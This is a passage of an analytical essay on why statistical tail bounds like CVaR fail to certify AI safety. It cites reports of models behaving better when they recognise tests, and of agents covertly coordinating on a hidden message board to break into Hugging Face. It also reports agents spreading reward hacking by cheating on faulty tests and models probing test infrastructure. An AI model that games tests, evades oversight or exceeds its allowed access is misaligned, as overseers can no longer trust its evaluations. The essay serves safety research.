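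Attackers deliberately change the mix of inputs. Gray Swan also reports 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people to break the safeguards of 26 models. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant made over 1,000, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Success must therefore depend heavily on who is trying and how many attempts they make. If the successful quarter made a quarter of the attempts, their success rate was about 11%, and traffic from people like them would be about four times as dangerous as the average across all participants.

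In practice, the failure rate on one kind of task can be thousands of times the average. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems during tests. The search found four incidents, or about eight per billion transcripts. Three of the four had already been found among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about 21 per million, or some 2,600 times higher. Those evaluations make up about 0.03% of the larger set, so a CVaR bound would have to hold at α = 0.0003 or below to protect a user whose work consisted entirely of such tasks.

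### What reweighting cannot cover

However small α is, CVaR on the test distribution does not cover inputs that the test could never have contained. Suppose every test prompt is plain text, but the released chatbot also accepts images. Two chatbots might both have zero loss on text, while the first also has zero loss on prompts with images and the second has a loss of 1 on every such prompt. Both have a CVaR of 0 on the test distribution at every α, and no calculation from the test results can distinguish them. If a tenth of prompts after release include images, the first chatbot has a mean loss of 0 and the second has a mean loss of 0.1.

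Atbir and colleagues use a definition that requires the reweighted distribution to be absolutely continuous with respect to the reference distribution, so any event with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability after reweighting. Their bounds for groups also assume that every group appears in the training sample.

Part of the guarantee still holds if a developer can limit the share of new inputs. If at most a fraction ν of queries are of a kind that the test never contained, and the rest are a permitted reweighting, the mean loss is at most (1 − ν) · CVaR + ν. With ν = 0.05 and a CVaR bound of 0.3, this is 0.335. This bound is far too loose for catastrophes. If one query in a million is new and every new query causes the maximum loss, the mean loss rises by at most 0.000001, but a model that answers a billion queries a day produces 1,000 maximum-loss outputs daily.

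The online method that Chen and colleagues published in 2026 needs no assumption about the mix of queries, but it converges very slowly for rare tails. With their constants, at α = 0.001, the excess over the CVaR limit is guaranteed to be below 0.1 only after about 6.3 trillion rounds, or 17 years at a billion queries a day. They attribute this slowness to CVaR's nonlinearity, since comparable methods for the mean loss converge as 1/T instead of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

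Even perfect online control of CVaR would give little protection against a single disaster. Among a billion losses, the worst thousandth contains a million cases, so one additional loss of 1 raises CVaR by at most 0.000001. The method also adjusts only after a loss has been observed, which is too late if the loss is irreversible.

### Systems that react to tests or to each other

The sampling theory assumes that each test result is drawn from a fixed distribution that testing doesn't change. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may violate this assumption. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from the models recognizing that they were being evaluated.

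Suppose a model recognizes 99% of tests as tests and never fails on those. Only the other 1% provide information about its behaviour in real use, so certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 300 billion tests without a failure instead of 3 billion. If the model recognizes every test, no number of tests is enough, because real use is then a kind of input that the tests never included, like the images in the example above. A developer can reduce the problem by sampling from actual traffic, which contains no signs of a test for the model to recognize, but this provides evidence only after release.

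Agents can also influence each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated there, and about 700 joined the attack. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), coordination let the agents pursue goals that none could have achieved alone.

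These agents shared one message board, so for many purposes they amount to one observation of one group. A tester who treated them as 1,200 independent runs would estimate that 58% join such an attack, with a margin of error under 3 percentage points. But if the evaluation were repeated, perhaps no agent would discover the board, and the rate would be zero.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this kind of influence directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. In the main model, 7% of agents broke the rule when working alone, but 94% broke it when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. When a reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of agents who saw the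 cheat still copied it. Susceptibility varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, cheating reached 30% where the planted honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings.

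Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this form of misalignment, and recommends letting agents see each other's graded work during evaluations. A bound can then apply to whole groups, but the sample size is the number of groups. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in Vaid's networks followed the rule. If the agents were independent, the 95% upper bound on the probability that an agent cheats would be 0.1%. If the 12 networks are the independent units, the 95% upper bound on the probability that a network contains any cheating is 22%.

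Failures after release can also be correlated, because copies of a model share the same weights and a prompt that makes one copy fail can spread to many users within hours. At a billion queries a day, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per query means an average of one failure a day, whether or not the failures are correlated. With correlation, however, that average could consist of 1,000 failures on one day in every thousand, which might be much harder to contain than one a day.

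### Harms that the loss does not register

A bound limits only what the loss measures. If a scorer detects a random half of all harmful outputs, a developer can correct the bound by doubling it. But if the scorer never detects a particular kind of harm, that kind adds nothing to the measured loss, and no multiplier can correct the bound for it.

Published rates of cheating vary with how thoroughly auditors check for it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When models were not instructed against cheating, 37.1% of successful runs involved it, or about 15% of all runs. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The two audits covered different models and conditions, so differences in detection explain only part of the gap. NIST warns that its figures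 reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

The kind of harm can also change. When Kouremetis added stricter warnings to the prompt, the measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test infrastructure. A loss that counted only web searches would have shown a larger improvement than there was.

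One reply is to measure how much the scorer misses. UK AISI checked its automated cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and still describes its rates as lower-bound estimates. If a monitor catches 100 out of 100 known cases, its miss rate for such cases is at most about 3% with 95% confidence, which would barely change a bound. But this check covers only the kinds of harm that people already know how to recognize. Incidents can also be missed because their transcripts are never selected for scoring. Anthropic missed its fourth incident at first because its search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model did have internet access.

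The harm represented by the maximum loss can also change from one model to the next. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, published by The Decoder, reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays constant. A new model would then have the same CVaR as its predecessor on a loss scale from 0 to 1, although a loss of 1 would represent much greater harm.

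### What developers rely on instead

The leading developers do not use tail bounds to argue that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on a chain of mostly qualitative claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder forms. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments and an alignment assessment. The limitations it lists include that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

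Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

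Unlike a tail bound, an argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe covers every input if it is correct, including inputs that no test contained. It limits the largest possible loss in the real world, not just the maximum of a harm score, and it remains valid however often people use the model.

The argument that a model is not capable of causing a catastrophe stops holding once models become capable enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer whose next model is capable of causing a catastrophe will need evidence about the model's behavior, which statistical tests measure.

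Supporters of statistical evidence can point out that a bound has a stated failure probability and stated assumptions that others can check, whereas a word like "unlikely" could mean 1% or 20%. Chen and colleagues call CVaR a principled objective for stress testing and red-teaming, but they also describe controlling tail risk as fundamentally difficult because testers rarely observe the relevant events. The main objections are still Butler and Finelli's argument about software and Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about test conditions and scoring.

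Suppose a developer runs 3 billion tests and the scorer flags no catastrophic outputs, but a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the tests left out the inputs that matter or that the scorer can't recognize the harm. If either is true, the tests put no limit on the risk of catastrophe, so the reviewer's overall probability of a catastrophe could be as high as about 1%. Another 3 billion tests of the same kind would not lower this upper limit. To halve it, the developer would need evidence that halves the reviewer's doubt about the inputs and the scorer.
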